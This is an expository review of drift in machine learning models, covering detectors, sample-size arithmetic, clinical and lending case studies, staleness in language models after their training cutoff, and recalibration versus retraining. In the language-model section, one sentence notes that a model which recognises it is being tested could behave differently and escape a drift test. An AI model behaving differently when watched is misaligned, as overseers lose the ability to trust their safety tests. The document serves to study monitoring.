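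Drift is also hard to detect in medicine because a correct warning can prevent the event it predicts. Suppose a model correctly gives 100 patients a 40% risk of a complication. If doctors treat all of them and the treatment halves the risk, about 20 patients have the complication instead of 40, and the model appears to have doubled the risk. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, show that ignoring this effect can raise the rate of false alarms. Checking only untreated patients only partly solves the problem, since most of them had low predicted risks. Their simulations also suggest that when doctors trust a model too much, it may take longer to discover that the model has deteriorated. They developed a monitoring procedure that accounts for treatment, and applied it to a calculator of the risk of nausea after surgery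 during the COVID-19 pandemic.

A hospital in this position has to decide what to measure. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) discusses a model that predicts unplanned readmission within 30 days, where patients with high scores tend to get more follow-up care. The hospital might want to know what would have happened to these patients without the warning. It can estimate this from ordinary records only by making further assumptions, and an experiment that withheld some scores at random would raise ethical objections.

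### The arithmetic of delay and false alarms

Even prompt and complete outcomes take time to accumulate. Suppose a hospital wants to notice if a model's sensitivity, the share of ill patients it flags, falls from 90% to 80%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of catching a real fall. The standard formula for the number of ill patients it needs is:

n = ((1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) / 0.1)² ≈ 69

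If 2% of patients have the disease, the hospital must establish the true diagnosis of about 3,450 patients to find 69 who are ill. At 50 patients a day, that takes 69 days, plus any wait for the diagnoses. Over that period, the model would miss about 14 ill patients instead of 7. Detecting a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 85% with the same reliability would take about 250 ill patients, or roughly 12,600 records.

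Operators can shorten the delay by accepting weaker evidence, but they then get more false alarms. A typical monitoring system runs many tests, for example one for each input. If it runs twenty independent tests a day, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Staff would then investigate false alarms on about 66 days a year. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. If each test has a 0.05% chance of a false alarm, false alarms occur on only about 1% of days. But if the hospital ran its sensitivity test at that stricter level, it would need about 175 ill patients instead of 69.

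### Comparing new inputs with old ones

Most monitoring without ground truth compares incoming data with reference data. A two-sample test checks whether two sets of records could plausibly have come from the same distribution. The most common one for a single numerical variable is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test. It compares the share of old records below each possible value with the share of new records below it, and takes the largest gap. If 40% of a bank's past applicants earned less than £30,000 and 55% of this month's do, the largest gap is at least 15 percentage points.

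Whether a gap is statistically significant depends on the number of records. With 100 old and 100 new records, chance alone produces a gap of about 19 points or more one time in twenty. With a million of each, a gap of 0.2 points is enough to be significant. A small firm could therefore overlook a large change, while a large firm would get alarms about trivial ones. Solozobov cites a study of deployed supply-chain models by Eck and colleagues, in which every KS test was highly significant but none of the differences mattered in practice.

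The test needs only inputs, but an image contains thousands of input values. In *Failing Loudly*, an early comparison of detection methods, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) first reduced each image to a few numbers and then tested those. The best reduction used the image classifier's outputs, with one KS test for each class and a Bonferroni correction. The researchers altered collections of handwritten digits and small photographs by adding noise, rotating images or removing examples of one class. With 100 new images, the best method detected 47% of the alterations, including 82% of large ones and 14% of small ones. With 10,000 images, it detected 79% of the alterations. Removing examples of one class, a form of label shift, was especially hard to detect, with rates of 7% at 100 images and 70% at 10,000.

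Some of the detected shifts did no harm. When the researchers trained a classifier on photographs of objects from one range of angles and tested it on another, the tests detected a shift but accuracy did not fall. The tests also detected a shift between the official training and test sets of the handwritten digits, which researchers had assumed to be random samples of the same data. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly further to the right than those in the test set.

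Rabanser and colleagues suggested a way to tell harmful shifts from harmless ones. They trained a second classifier to distinguish new images from old, then checked the model's answers on the images this classifier was most confident were new. This approximated the model's accuracy well and required correct answers for only one in a hundred to one in a thousand images. The method suits cases where a person can supply the correct answer immediately, as with a photograph, but not those where the answer comes later, as with a loan that has yet to mature.

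The population stability index (PSI), common in credit scoring, measures the size of a change instead of its statistical significance. The operator divides the reference data into bins and compares the share of records in each bin then (p) and now (q):

PSI = Σ (q − p) × ln(q/p)

By convention, a population stability index (PSI) above 0.2 triggers an alarm. The spam filter misclassified 2% of English emails and 20% of Spanish ones. If Spanish mail rises from 10% to 50% of the total, the PSI for language is about 0.88, which triggers the alarm. If it rises only to 20%, the PSI is about 0.08 and there is no alarm, even though the filter's total error rises from 3.8% to 5.6%. The index doesn't account for which inputs the model handles badly.

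With small batches, chance alone can also raise the PSI. With ten bins, a large reference set and no drift, a batch of 50 records gives an average PSI of about 0.18, close to the alarm level. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, measured the effect by drawing 30 daily batches from a public data set of about 30,000 people's incomes and comparing each with a fixed reference. All the batches came from the same data, so every alarm was false. The table gives the average number of days with an alarm, out of 30, over five repetitions.

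| Detector | 50 records a day | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 30.0 | 29.0 | 12.2 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| KS test | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Classifier trained to tell new records from old | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

The PSI results fit the arithmetic, but the low figures for the KS test may be unreliable. Testing 14 inputs independently at the 5% level should produce a false alarm on about half of all days. Singh writes that the Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms, yet the detailed results are identical with and without it. The software may have applied the correction in both runs.

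In the same study, Singh simulated drift by shifting people's ages. The KS test detected up to 90% of the days with drift, while another common method, maximum mean discrepancy, detected almost none at its default settings.

### Tracking errors

When outcomes are available, an operator can monitor the error rate directly. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up the amount by which each measurement exceeds an acceptable level plus a small allowance, and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. Measurements below the level plus the allowance reduce the total, which never drops below zero. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, applied this method to the gap between groups in how often a model gives a positive prediction. The acceptable gap was 0.1, the allowance 0.01 and the limit 0.1. A steady gap of 0.14 adds 0.03 each time, so the alarm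 comes at the fourth measurement, while a steady gap of 0.105 never triggers one. Measuring this gap doesn't require outcomes, since it depends only on predictions. Narla tested the method only on a simulated shift.

Other detectors also track the model's errors. DDM uses the binomial distribution to set limits for the error rate, as a factory's control chart does for defects. ADWIN looks for a significant change in the average error over a window of recent cases. All of these detectors need the true answer for each case, and they can show that errors have risen but not why.

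Detectors that track a model's errors can be misleading. In *What Changed?*, Oda (2026) tested detectors on artificial streams of 20,000 cases, some with a change halfway through and some without. At its default settings, DDM raised alarms in 80% of the streams with no change, and ADWIN missed 60% of the changes in one type of concept drift. Error trackers also raised alarms when only the mix of inputs had changed (covariate shift), so an operator who retrained after every alarm would sometimes do so needlessly. In one test, retraining after covariate shift used 2,000 correct answers and improved accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. A detector that compared only inputs missed every concept drift.

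Oda's alternative compares both the inputs and the relation between inputs and answers. In 40 monitored runs, it produced no false alarms, missed no drift and always identified the type of drift correctly. With so few runs, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as about 9%, and the streams were artificial and simple. Late ground truth delayed the detection of concept drift, which took about 1,300 cases with immediate answers, 2,300 when answers arrived 1,000 cases late, and 3,300 when they arrived 2,000 cases late. Detection of covariate shift was unaffected, because it does not use the answers.

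Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, used more realistic data. They introduced artificial changes at random points in seven real data sets and tested 14 detectors, running 50 trials of each combination. A detector that monitors only inputs ranked first on every data set when the researchers abruptly rearranged the input columns, but its average rank was 13.1 out of 14 when they swapped the correct answers for one class. Two detectors that track errors did best overall. Most detectors did worse on gradual changes than on abrupt ones.

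Cerqueira and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark favours detectors that track a model's errors, because every true answer arrives immediately. They also shuffled the data to remove any existing drift, which removed seasonal patterns and trends too. Their results are therefore a better guide to how detectors compare than to how any of them would perform in a bank.

Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026), in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, propose looking for a model's weak points before release instead of waiting for an alarm. They fitted equations to a survey on mental health in the technology industry, then generated artificial respondents while gradually changing particular relationships in the equations. The aim is to find the smallest change that pushes a classifier's performance below a chosen limit. They report that this exposed weaknesses that standard statistical monitors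 did not detect. The results depend on how accurate the equations are, and the equations assume linear relationships and no important unmeasured causes.

### Sequential tests

An ordinary statistical test limits the chance of a false alarm each time it is run. An operator who runs it every day at the 1% level has a 97% chance of at least one false alarm within a year. Sequential methods limit the chance of any false alarm over the whole monitoring period. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes its sequential method as a series of bets.

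WATCH measures how strange each new case is, for example by how far the prediction was from the true value. It then calculates a p-value, roughly the share of cases that are at least as strange. An imaginary gambler starts with £1 and bets on each p-value before it is known. One possible bet multiplies the money by 1.5 − p, so a p-value of 0.1 turns £1 into £1.40 and a p-value of 0.9 turns it into 60p. Without drift, the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and this bet gains nothing on average. If strange cases become common, the winnings compound, and fourteen p-values of 0.1 in a row turn £1 into about £111. Without drift, the chance that the money ever reaches c times the starting sum is at most 1/c, so an alarm set at £100 has at most a 1% chance of ever going off falsely, however long the monitoring lasts.

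WATCH also adjusts for mild changes in the inputs by giving more weight to earlier cases that resemble the new ones. Prinster and colleagues use the example of a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An influx of young adults, for whom the model already predicts well, should not cause an alarm. An alarm should occur if the population is much older than the one in the training data, or if a new microbe appears that is especially dangerous to children. A second monitor, which uses only the inputs, helps to distinguish these two harmful cases. The likely cause is an extreme covariate shift if both monitors raise an alarm, and concept drift if only the main one does.

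The researchers compared WATCH with an earlier sequential method on three real data sets with artificial drift added, allowing each method a 1% chance of a false alarm. On medical spending data, WATCH needed an average of 116 cases to detect the change, compared with 537 for the earlier method. The figures were 190 and 603 for bicycle rentals, and 173 and 803 for superconducting materials. A clinic that confirms one outcome a day would take almost four months to collect 116 cases.

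Early versions of the paper left out a condition that the main theorem needs. Prinster and colleagues corrected this after finding a counterexample with three observations, and report that the condition holds in the setting they tested. Oda wrote a new implementation of WATCH and found that it detected sharp changes quickly, within 34 to 51 cases. But it missed three of five subtler changes, and on two of five streams without drift it raised alarms at every threshold Oda tried. These results apply to Oda's implementation, in a comparison designed to test Oda's own method. The limit on false alarms also assumes that WATCH has estimated the change in inputs correctly, so a poor estimate alone can cause an alarm.

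### Detectors on real drift

In almost all of these experiments, the researchers created the drift, so they knew when it began and could count misses and false alarms. In real data, it is usually unknown when drift began, and several things change at once.

Solozobov trained a simple model on loans that the online lender Lending Club made in 2008, then ran four monitors that work without loan outcomes on each year's loans from 2009 to 2018, about 1.37 million in all. Even before Solozobov added artificial drift, the PSI of the inputs was above 0.5 every year, and the combined alert reached its highest level, "critical", in 2011 and stayed there. Defaults rose from 13% of loans in 2009 to 27% in 2017, so the data had certainly changed. But an alert that stays at "critical" for eight years does not tell a lender when to act. This was a stress test, since few lenders would keep a model for a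 decade.

Solozobov then reversed the recorded outcomes of up to 25% of loans without changing the inputs. All four monitors gave exactly the same readings as before, as they had to, since none of them uses outcomes. But the test shows the invisible cut-off at the scale of a real loan book. Adding noise to the inputs did change the readings, though sometimes only slightly. In 2013, for example, the PSI of the inputs was 1.94 with the noise and 1.89 without it. The experiment included both versions, so they could be compared, but a lender would have only one.

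Some evidence comes from real drift in hospitals rather than simulations. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* used 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital system in Ontario, taken before and after COVID-19 emerged. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, a later study of chest X-ray monitoring, cites it as evidence that signals based on images or on a model's outputs can change differently from the model's overall performance. A hospital that relied on these signals to judge accuracy could see a loss where there was none, or miss a real one.

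The evidence from Toronto is more encouraging, and it comes from real drift. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* covers 143,049 patients at seven hospitals. A monitoring system that did not use outcome data detected significant shifts linked to demographics, hospital type, admission sources and laboratory tests. Updating the model when the system detected drift improved the model's performance during the pandemic. But the pandemic changed many inputs at once, which is the kind of drift that such monitors are best placed to detect.

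### Language models

A conventional model chooses among a few answers, each of which eventually proves right or wrong. A language model can express the same correct answer in thousands of ways, and a summary or a piece of advice may have no single correct version. The model's answers may also vary when nothing has changed. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, repeatedly sent the same prompts to two models released in 2024, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B, to measure this variation. A drift test has to find a change larger than this variation.

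*RADE* (2026) proposes a simple statistic for comparing two versions of a system: the share of test requests for which the type of outcome changes, for example from answering to refusing. Random variation can raise this share even when the system has not changed. If a model refuses a borderline request 10% of the time, two runs of the same version will disagree about it 18% of the time. The statistic also misses changes within a type. If a new version recommends the wrong dose of a drug where the old one recommended the right dose, the statistic does not count the change, because both versions answered. *RADE* therefore recommends scoring correctness separately.

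Detecting a small change in a chatbot's behaviour takes many answers. If one version refuses 95% of dangerous requests and the next refuses only 90%, a tester would need about 340 answers from each version to detect the drop, with the same error rates as in the hospital example. The requests must also be representative, and the tester needs a reliable way to decide what counts as a refusal.

Another approach is to compare the whole distribution of responses over time. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) allows comparison with either the previous period or the original baseline. The choice matters for slow drift. If the share of harmful answers rises by one percentage point a month, each monthly change may look like noise, but a comparison with the baseline after a year shows a rise of twelve points. When data are scarce, the framework groups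 similar requests, which assumes that differences within a group do not matter.

Many systems reduce text to a number that a conventional detector can handle. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) applies the KS test to the scores of a classifier that rates text as safe or unsafe, using the first 100 or 200 scores as a fixed reference. With a reference that small, the test can distinguish only large changes from chance. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats the choice of alarm threshold as the central problem, as in older work on detecting changes, because a lower threshold shortens the delay but produces more false alarms. Neither approach solves the problem of the moving cut-off, since a score can stay the same while the correct answer to a question changes. For example, a chatbot that gives last year's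 tax rate is as fluent and confident as it was when the rate was correct.

Some operators use a second language model as a judge to supply the missing ground truth. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines many such automatic judgements with a small number of true ones, which allow the method to correct for the judge's mistakes, and includes a test on a language model. Methods that use no true outcomes can guarantee a limit on false alarms only if they assume that the model's probabilities are well calibrated. A judge can also drift, because its scores may change when its developer updates it, even though the monitored model has not changed.

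Test conditions can also hide drift. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a behavioural test tried on models that the researchers had deliberately made to drift by known amounts. When the test finds no drift, it reports how much could still have gone unnoticed, which few monitoring methods do. In models that reason before answering, a few hundred tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning hid most of the drift. A model could therefore pass a safety test with reasoning switched on, then fail the same test after a business switched it off to save money, so the paper recommends testing in both modes. It is not yet known whether reasoning hides drift as thoroughly in larger models. The test also cannot detect drift in a model that recognises it is being tested and behaves differently.

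## Experiments that test models on later data

Researchers can use old records to measure real drift without waiting for it to happen. They train a model on records up to some date, then have it predict the outcomes of later cases, which they already know. With hospital records from 2010 to 2020, for example, they can train a model on the first five years, then test it on the next five in an afternoon. Old records can still lack some outcomes, such as those of applicants a bank rejected.

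Later cases may also be harder for any model, old or new. If the error rises from 5% to 8%, part of the rise may have nothing to do with the model's age. Careful studies therefore train a second model on data from the later period and compare both on the same cases. Even with this comparison, the main limit of the design is that nobody acted on the predictions, for example by treating a patient. These tests can therefore measure errors but not harm, and they leave out the performative effects that arise when people respond to a model.

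### Conventional prediction models

In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (2022), Vela, Sharp and colleagues tested four standard types of model: a linear regression, a random forest (which averages many decision trees), gradient boosting (which adds trees one at a time, each correcting the last) and a neural network. Their 32 data sets covered flight delays at 15 American airports, the prices of 11 shares, delays at four outpatient clinics, and the temperature and humidity in Basel. In 20,000 simulated releases, they trained a model on one year of data up to a random date and tested it after a random delay. They divided its mean squared error on the later data by its error at release, so a result of 2 means the error had doubled.

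Quality degraded in 91% of the 128 pairings of model and data set. Degradation meant any rise in relative error as the model aged, so the 91% can include slight losses as well as severe ones. Flights and share prices make up 26 of the 32 data sets, so the result mostly reflects those two kinds of data.

Vela and colleagues chose data without abrupt changes, and models that predicted well at first, to see whether quality could fall without an obvious warning. On one data set, a neural network was accurate for about a year and then failed badly, while a linear regression model stayed accurate. In other cases the typical error hardly changed, but the gap between the better and worse predictions widened.

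"Temporal quality degradation in AI models" concludes that "AI aging" is a separate phenomenon from drift. That conclusion is too strong, because a fixed model's average error can change only if the data change. The results may simply show that the same slow change in the data can harm one model much more than another. For example, a random forest predicts by averaging past outcomes, so unlike a linear regression, it can never forecast a share price above the highest in its training year.

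*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) compared ordinary training with 12 alternatives on six tasks to see whether special training methods would help. Some update the model period by period, some look for patterns that hold in every period, and one averages several versions of the model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, except for deaths in hospital, where it gives the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived, so 50% is no better than guessing.

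| Task | New cases from the training years | Later years, ordinary training | Later years, best of the 13 methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender of a pupil in a yearbook photograph | 98.0 | 79.5 | 84.3 |
| Land use in a satellite image | 58.1 | 54.1 | 54.1 |
| Readmission to hospital within 15 days | 73.0 | 61.3 | 66.4 |
| Death in hospital (AUC) | 90.9 | 72.9 | 78.0 |
| Topic of a news headline | 79.4 | 70.4 | 71.2 |
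| Field of a scientific paper | 53.8 | 45.9 | 50.4 |

The table can't show how common such losses are, because Yao and colleagues only included data sets on which performance dropped. None of the methods tested closed the gap. The best method differed from task to task, and an operator would not have known in advance which one to pick. Updating the model period by period raised accuracy on scientific papers from 45.9% to 50.3%, but lowered the AUC for predicting deaths from 72.9% to 63.4%. The results for deaths varied between repeated runs, with a standard deviation of nine points for ordinary training, so smaller differences there may be due to chance.

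Errors did not always grow with time. The yearbook models, trained on photographs taken before 1970, did better on pictures from the early 1990s than on those from the early 1980s.

*Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (Nestor, McDermott and colleagues, 2019) tested models on data from a Boston hospital that replaced the record system in its intensive care units in 2008. The new system changed the code for every measurement at once, so the code for heart rate went from 211 to 220045. The researchers built models that used a patient's first 24 hours of data to predict death in intensive care, and retrained them each year on all earlier records. With the raw codes as inputs, the AUC of a random forest fell by up to 0.29. When they grouped the 181 codes into 68 clinical concepts, so that both heart-rate codes went into the same input, the largest fall was 0.06. For logistic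 regression, the largest fall was 0.13 with the raw codes and 0.01 with the grouped ones.

Most of the loss therefore came from changes in record-keeping. Annual retraining did not prevent it because the older records contained none of the new codes. One of the neural networks began to recover only after about two years of new data.

Nestor and colleagues also showed how ordinary testing hides the problem. The random forest with raw codes had an AUC of 0.82 when they shuffled records from all years together, as other researchers using this data set had done, but an average of 0.76 when they tested it only on future years. With the grouped inputs, the two figures were almost the same, at 0.86 and 0.85.

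### Good rankings, wrong probabilities

A model can keep ranking cases as well as before while its predicted probabilities become less accurate. In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) built seven models on 2003 admissions to US veterans' hospitals and tested them on admissions from the next nine years. All seven continued to rank patients about equally well, with an AUC of about 0.75, but increasingly overestimated their risk. Over the same period, the share of patients who developed a kidney injury in hospital fell from 7.7% to 6.2%.

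If that fall were pure label shift, a patient with a score of 20% would have had a true risk of about 16.5% by the end. Everyone's odds would shrink by the same factor, so the order of the patients would stay the same and the error would not show up in the AUC.

*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers compared the predictions of EuroSCORE, a model of the risk of death after heart surgery, with the outcomes of 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland. In 2001, the average predicted risk was 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By 2011, the predicted risk had risen to 7.6%, partly because patients were older, while the actual death rate had fallen to 2.8%. The AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 throughout.

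Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, found the same pattern with a current method. They trained a gradient boosting model to predict which emergency patients would need admission, using visits to a hospital in Perth, Australia, in 2016 and 2017. They then tested it on 455,496 visits over the next six years. Its average AUC was slightly higher in the later years (0.875) than in the training period (0.860). But the sum of its predicted probabilities, which a bed manager uses to estimate how many beds the hospital will need, went from almost exactly right to wrong by an average of 7.4 beds a day, or roughly 12% of the approximately 62 patients admitted daily.

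The same study shows a weakness of alarms based on inputs. The population stability index for the patient's main complaint was above 0.25, a common threshold for serious drift, in 23 of the 24 quarters. Yet in 2018 the original model did about as well as versions the researchers had retrained.

The effect of wrong probabilities depends on how people use them. A nurse who sees the highest-risk patients first needs only a correct ranking, but a rule to treat everyone with a risk above 10% depends on accurate probabilities. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* tested models for kidney injury, sepsis and delirium over several years. Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium, but an analysis that weighed useful treatments against unnecessary ones found no loss of clinical value.

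It is also unclear which types of model hold their calibration best. In the veterans' data, the overestimates grew over time for the regressions but stayed small for the random forest and neural network. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (Davis, 2017) found an exception for deaths within 30 days, where one regression, which penalised large coefficients, drifted no more than the random forest. However, a 2025 review, *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, describes a study of readmissions in which logistic regression kept its calibration across later periods better than tree-based models did. A regulator would have little basis for preferring one type on these grounds.

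### Is it time or place?

Some researchers object that too much of the variation in models' performance is attributed to time. Van Calster and colleagues argue that performance varies between hospitals as well as over time, because patients, equipment and measurement practices differ. For one model of deaths from COVID-19, tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries, they report that the ratio of actual to predicted deaths in a new group could plausibly be anywhere from 0.23 to 1.89. EuroSCORE's ratio fell from about 0.73 to 0.37 in ten years, which is a large change but much smaller than the range between places.

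Moving a model to a different place can affect its performance in the same way as the passage of time. *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification*, a 2026 study of thyroid cancer, tested a model on patients from a different centre. The AUC was still close to 0.90, but the model predicted about 1.6 times as many events as occurred. Davis and colleagues saw the same pattern over nine years in the veterans' hospitals.

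Some reported drift may be poor transfer from one place to another. If a study pools many hospitals and the share of patients from each one changes, the model's average performance can change even if nothing changes within any hospital. The satellite images in Wild-Time come from data that separate locations as well as years, so part of the four-point drop may be due to new places. This concern applies less to the tests by Vela, Nestor and Williams, which kept to the same airport, clinic or hospital throughout.

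The two problems also overlap. Nestor and colleagues note that an earlier team, led by Gong, used the 2008 change of record system as a stand-in for moving a model to another hospital. Still, the distinction matters for safety rules, because a developer can test a model at a new hospital before release but cannot test it on data that doesn't exist yet. Van Calster and colleagues recommend a local test before a hospital adopts a model, followed by monitoring and updates.

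### Language models and the training cutoff

*Mind the Gap* (Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues, 2021) provided early evidence of how language models perform on text written after their cutoff, the date at which their training text ends. It compared pairs of models trained on equal amounts of text. One model in each pair had nothing written after September 2017, while the other also had text from 2018 and 2019, the period of the test. The measure was perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. The model without the newer text had a perplexity 6% higher on one collection of news, 16% higher on another and 8% higher on scientific abstracts, and the gap widened with time. A model 60% larger went out of date just as fast.

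The effect of older training data on answers depended on the task. Lazaridou and colleagues asked models who held certain government posts in 2019, and accuracy fell substantially as the training data got older. But when each question came with a news article that contained the answer, a model trained to the end of 2008 did exactly as well on questions from 2009 as a model trained to the end of 2009.

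Those models had fewer than 450 million parameters, so the percentages are out of date, but newer experiments of similar size have found the same pattern. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, trained separate models on web text from single years and tested each on every other year. The models did worse the further the test year was from the training year, and their performance dropped more on later text than on earlier text.

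Larger models lose accuracy too. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), a paper on legal questions, cites work by Zhu and colleagues in which newer models were more capable but often declined faster on tasks about the period after their release. It also describes a test in which eight major models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, did much worse on questions needing an up-to-date verdict. They often gave outdated answers because older literature dominated their training text.

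Staleness is harder to measure in the largest models. Thomas and colleagues tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on dated questions. Scores fell for later years on a test about scientific citations and rose on a test about news. But the questions in both tests ended by 2025, before the models' training cutoff, so neither trend shows how the models perform on data from after the cutoff. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports stated cutoffs as late as June 2026 for the newest models, which leaves only a few months of later material for testing. Some developers state no cutoff, and *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that stated dates can be wrong by months or years. It also found that a single model can have several partial cutoffs, because different phases of training use text from different periods.

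A model may also have seen the older test questions during training, which would inflate its scores on them and make the drop after the cutoff look like staleness. *Test of Time* (2025) tested eight leading models on questions about scientific papers published over 26 months. Performance did not decline after the cutoff when a language model had written the questions, but it did when the researchers turned the same papers into fill-in-the-blank questions. Rewording existing programming problems, without changing their solutions, also removed a decline that earlier work had reported.

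Facts that have changed give a cleaner test. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) uses 225 facts that changed after February 2026, such as which club a footballer plays for. GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest model of its generation, gave the current answer to 23.3% of open questions without web search and 93.5% with it. Six other model set-ups scored between 85.8% and 95.4% when the researchers gave them a fixed set of search results that always included a page with the right answer. These percentages exclude questions that a model declined to answer.

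Search therefore closes most of the gap, at least for simple facts, without changing the model's parameters. In most of the remaining errors, the model had the evidence but did not use it properly. Luna, for example, searched PayPal's site but opened no page, and confirmed that someone replaced five months earlier was still chief executive. When models answered from search snippets alone, 6.4% of answers were out of date, compared with 1.3% when they opened a page and cited it. On 50 claims about sport, one model accepted 14 outdated ones when it had to find the page itself, and none when the researchers gave it the page. A smaller model given the page still accepted 8 of 49.

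### Recalibrate, retrain or leave alone

If a model still ranks cases well and only its probabilities have drifted, an operator may need only to recalibrate it, adjusting its outputs without changing the rest of the model. For EuroSCORE's final year, multiplying every patient's odds by about 0.35 would bring the predictions roughly into line with the actual death rate, and a predicted risk of 10% would become 3.7%. This correction requires estimating one number, whereas full retraining estimates every parameter again. *A Transfer Learning Approach to Correct the Temporal Performance Drift* warns that retraining on new data alone can lead to overfitting, in which a model learns chance patterns in a small sample. More elaborate updates may not be worth the trouble. According to *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department*, a comparison by Siregar and colleagues found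 that several ways of updating EuroSCORE brought similar gains.

Recalibration cannot restore a model's lost ability to rank cases correctly. It would not have fixed the random forest in Boston, which needed a way to match the old codes to the new ones that meant the same thing.

In Perth, Williams and colleagues retrained their model on all the data collected so far, and its average error fell from 7.4 beds a day to 4.0 when they retrained every six months and 4.5 when they retrained every three months. (The paper's abstract swaps these two figures.) The difference between the schedules was within the range of chance, so retraining twice as often had no clear benefit. Davis and colleagues advise against relying only on a fixed schedule, and would also update a model when its performance starts to change quickly.

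Even with retraining, the bed error in Perth grew over the six years. Williams and colleagues suggest that older records outweighed recent changes, since each new version was trained on all the data back to 2016. But when Vela and colleagues trained a neural network on three months of weather data instead of a full year, its errors rose and fell with the seasons and reached higher peaks. In Boston, using the full history worked best for most models once the inputs were grouped, though a tenfold increase in data added little accuracy. The right training window depends on how fast the data change and whether they follow a cycle, so an operator has to test several windows on past records.

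Frequent small updates can make a model forget what it learned earlier. When Lazaridou and colleagues kept updating their language models as new text arrived, the models declined more slowly on later text but got worse on older text. That may be acceptable for a news service, but not for a system that must also answer questions about old contracts. If drift hasn't affected any decisions, as with the sepsis and delirium models, leaving the model unchanged avoids the risks of updating it.

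Retraining is most likely to help when the world has changed for reasons unrelated to the model and the new records are plentiful and complete. It can do harm when the model's predictions have affected the new records. In the earlier example of 100 patients with a 40% risk of a complication, only about 20 had it, because doctors acted on the model's warning. A model retrained on those records would score the next 100 such patients at 20%. If the hospital treats only patients above 30%, these patients would go untreated, and about 40 would have the complication.

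Vaid and colleagues simulated this kind of effect in 2023 with 130,000 intensive care admissions. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) summarises the results. When a hospital used a model that predicted deaths and then retrained it once, the model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, so it raised more false alarms about patients who would have survived. In a second scenario, the hospital was already using a model for kidney injury when the model for deaths was first trained. The model for deaths lost 8% to 15% of its specificity, although it had never been used. When the hospital used both models at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

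In all three scenarios, models trained on the altered records did worse than the original. The size of the losses depends on the researchers' assumptions about how doctors respond to warnings and how well the treatments work, so these figures are not estimates for any real hospital. The data came from two health systems. HealthDay's *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting* (2023) reports that no single updating method preserved performance in every case.

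Most proposed remedies require the hospital to know which patients received different care because of a prediction. Vaid and colleagues recommend that hospitals start recording this, and that developers simulate their updating plan at each site before releasing a model there. In *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, an announcement from the team's own institution, Mount Sinai, Vaid argues that the findings also apply to predictive models outside health care. Those would include models used by the bank whose interest rates affect its own default records.

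## Experiments that change the training data

When developers retrain or fine-tune a model, they can also change behaviour they meant to leave alone, because all of the model's answers depend on the same parameters. Ordinary fine-tuning fits the model to the new examples without constraining its other answers.

A simple spam filter shows how fine-tuning on some emails can change how a model treats others. Suppose the filter adds up a weight for certain words and blocks any email that scores above 1. "Unsubscribe" weighs 0.4, "offer" 0.5 and "account" 0.5. A newsletter with the words "unsubscribe" and "offer" scores 0.9 and gets through, and so does a bank alert with "unsubscribe" and "account". Staff then report the newsletter as junk, and fine-tuning on their reports raises the weight of "unsubscribe" to 0.6. Both emails now score 1.1, so the filter blocks the bank alert too, although nobody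 reported it. In a language model, billions of parameters each affect many kinds of answer, so side effects are much harder to foresee.

### Updates that break what used to work

Even an update that improves accuracy can reverse many individual decisions. Suppose a lender's old model is right about 900 of 1,000 past applicants and its new model is right about 910. The new model could correct ten mistakes and change nothing else, or it could correct all 100 old mistakes and make 90 new ones, giving 190 applicants a different decision. The share of changed predictions, called churn, could therefore be anything from 1% to 19%. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues, 2024) uses the same accuracy figures to make this point. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) proves that churn can't exceed the sum of the two models'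 error rates, here 10% plus 9%, and notes that the actual figure can't be determined from accuracy alone.

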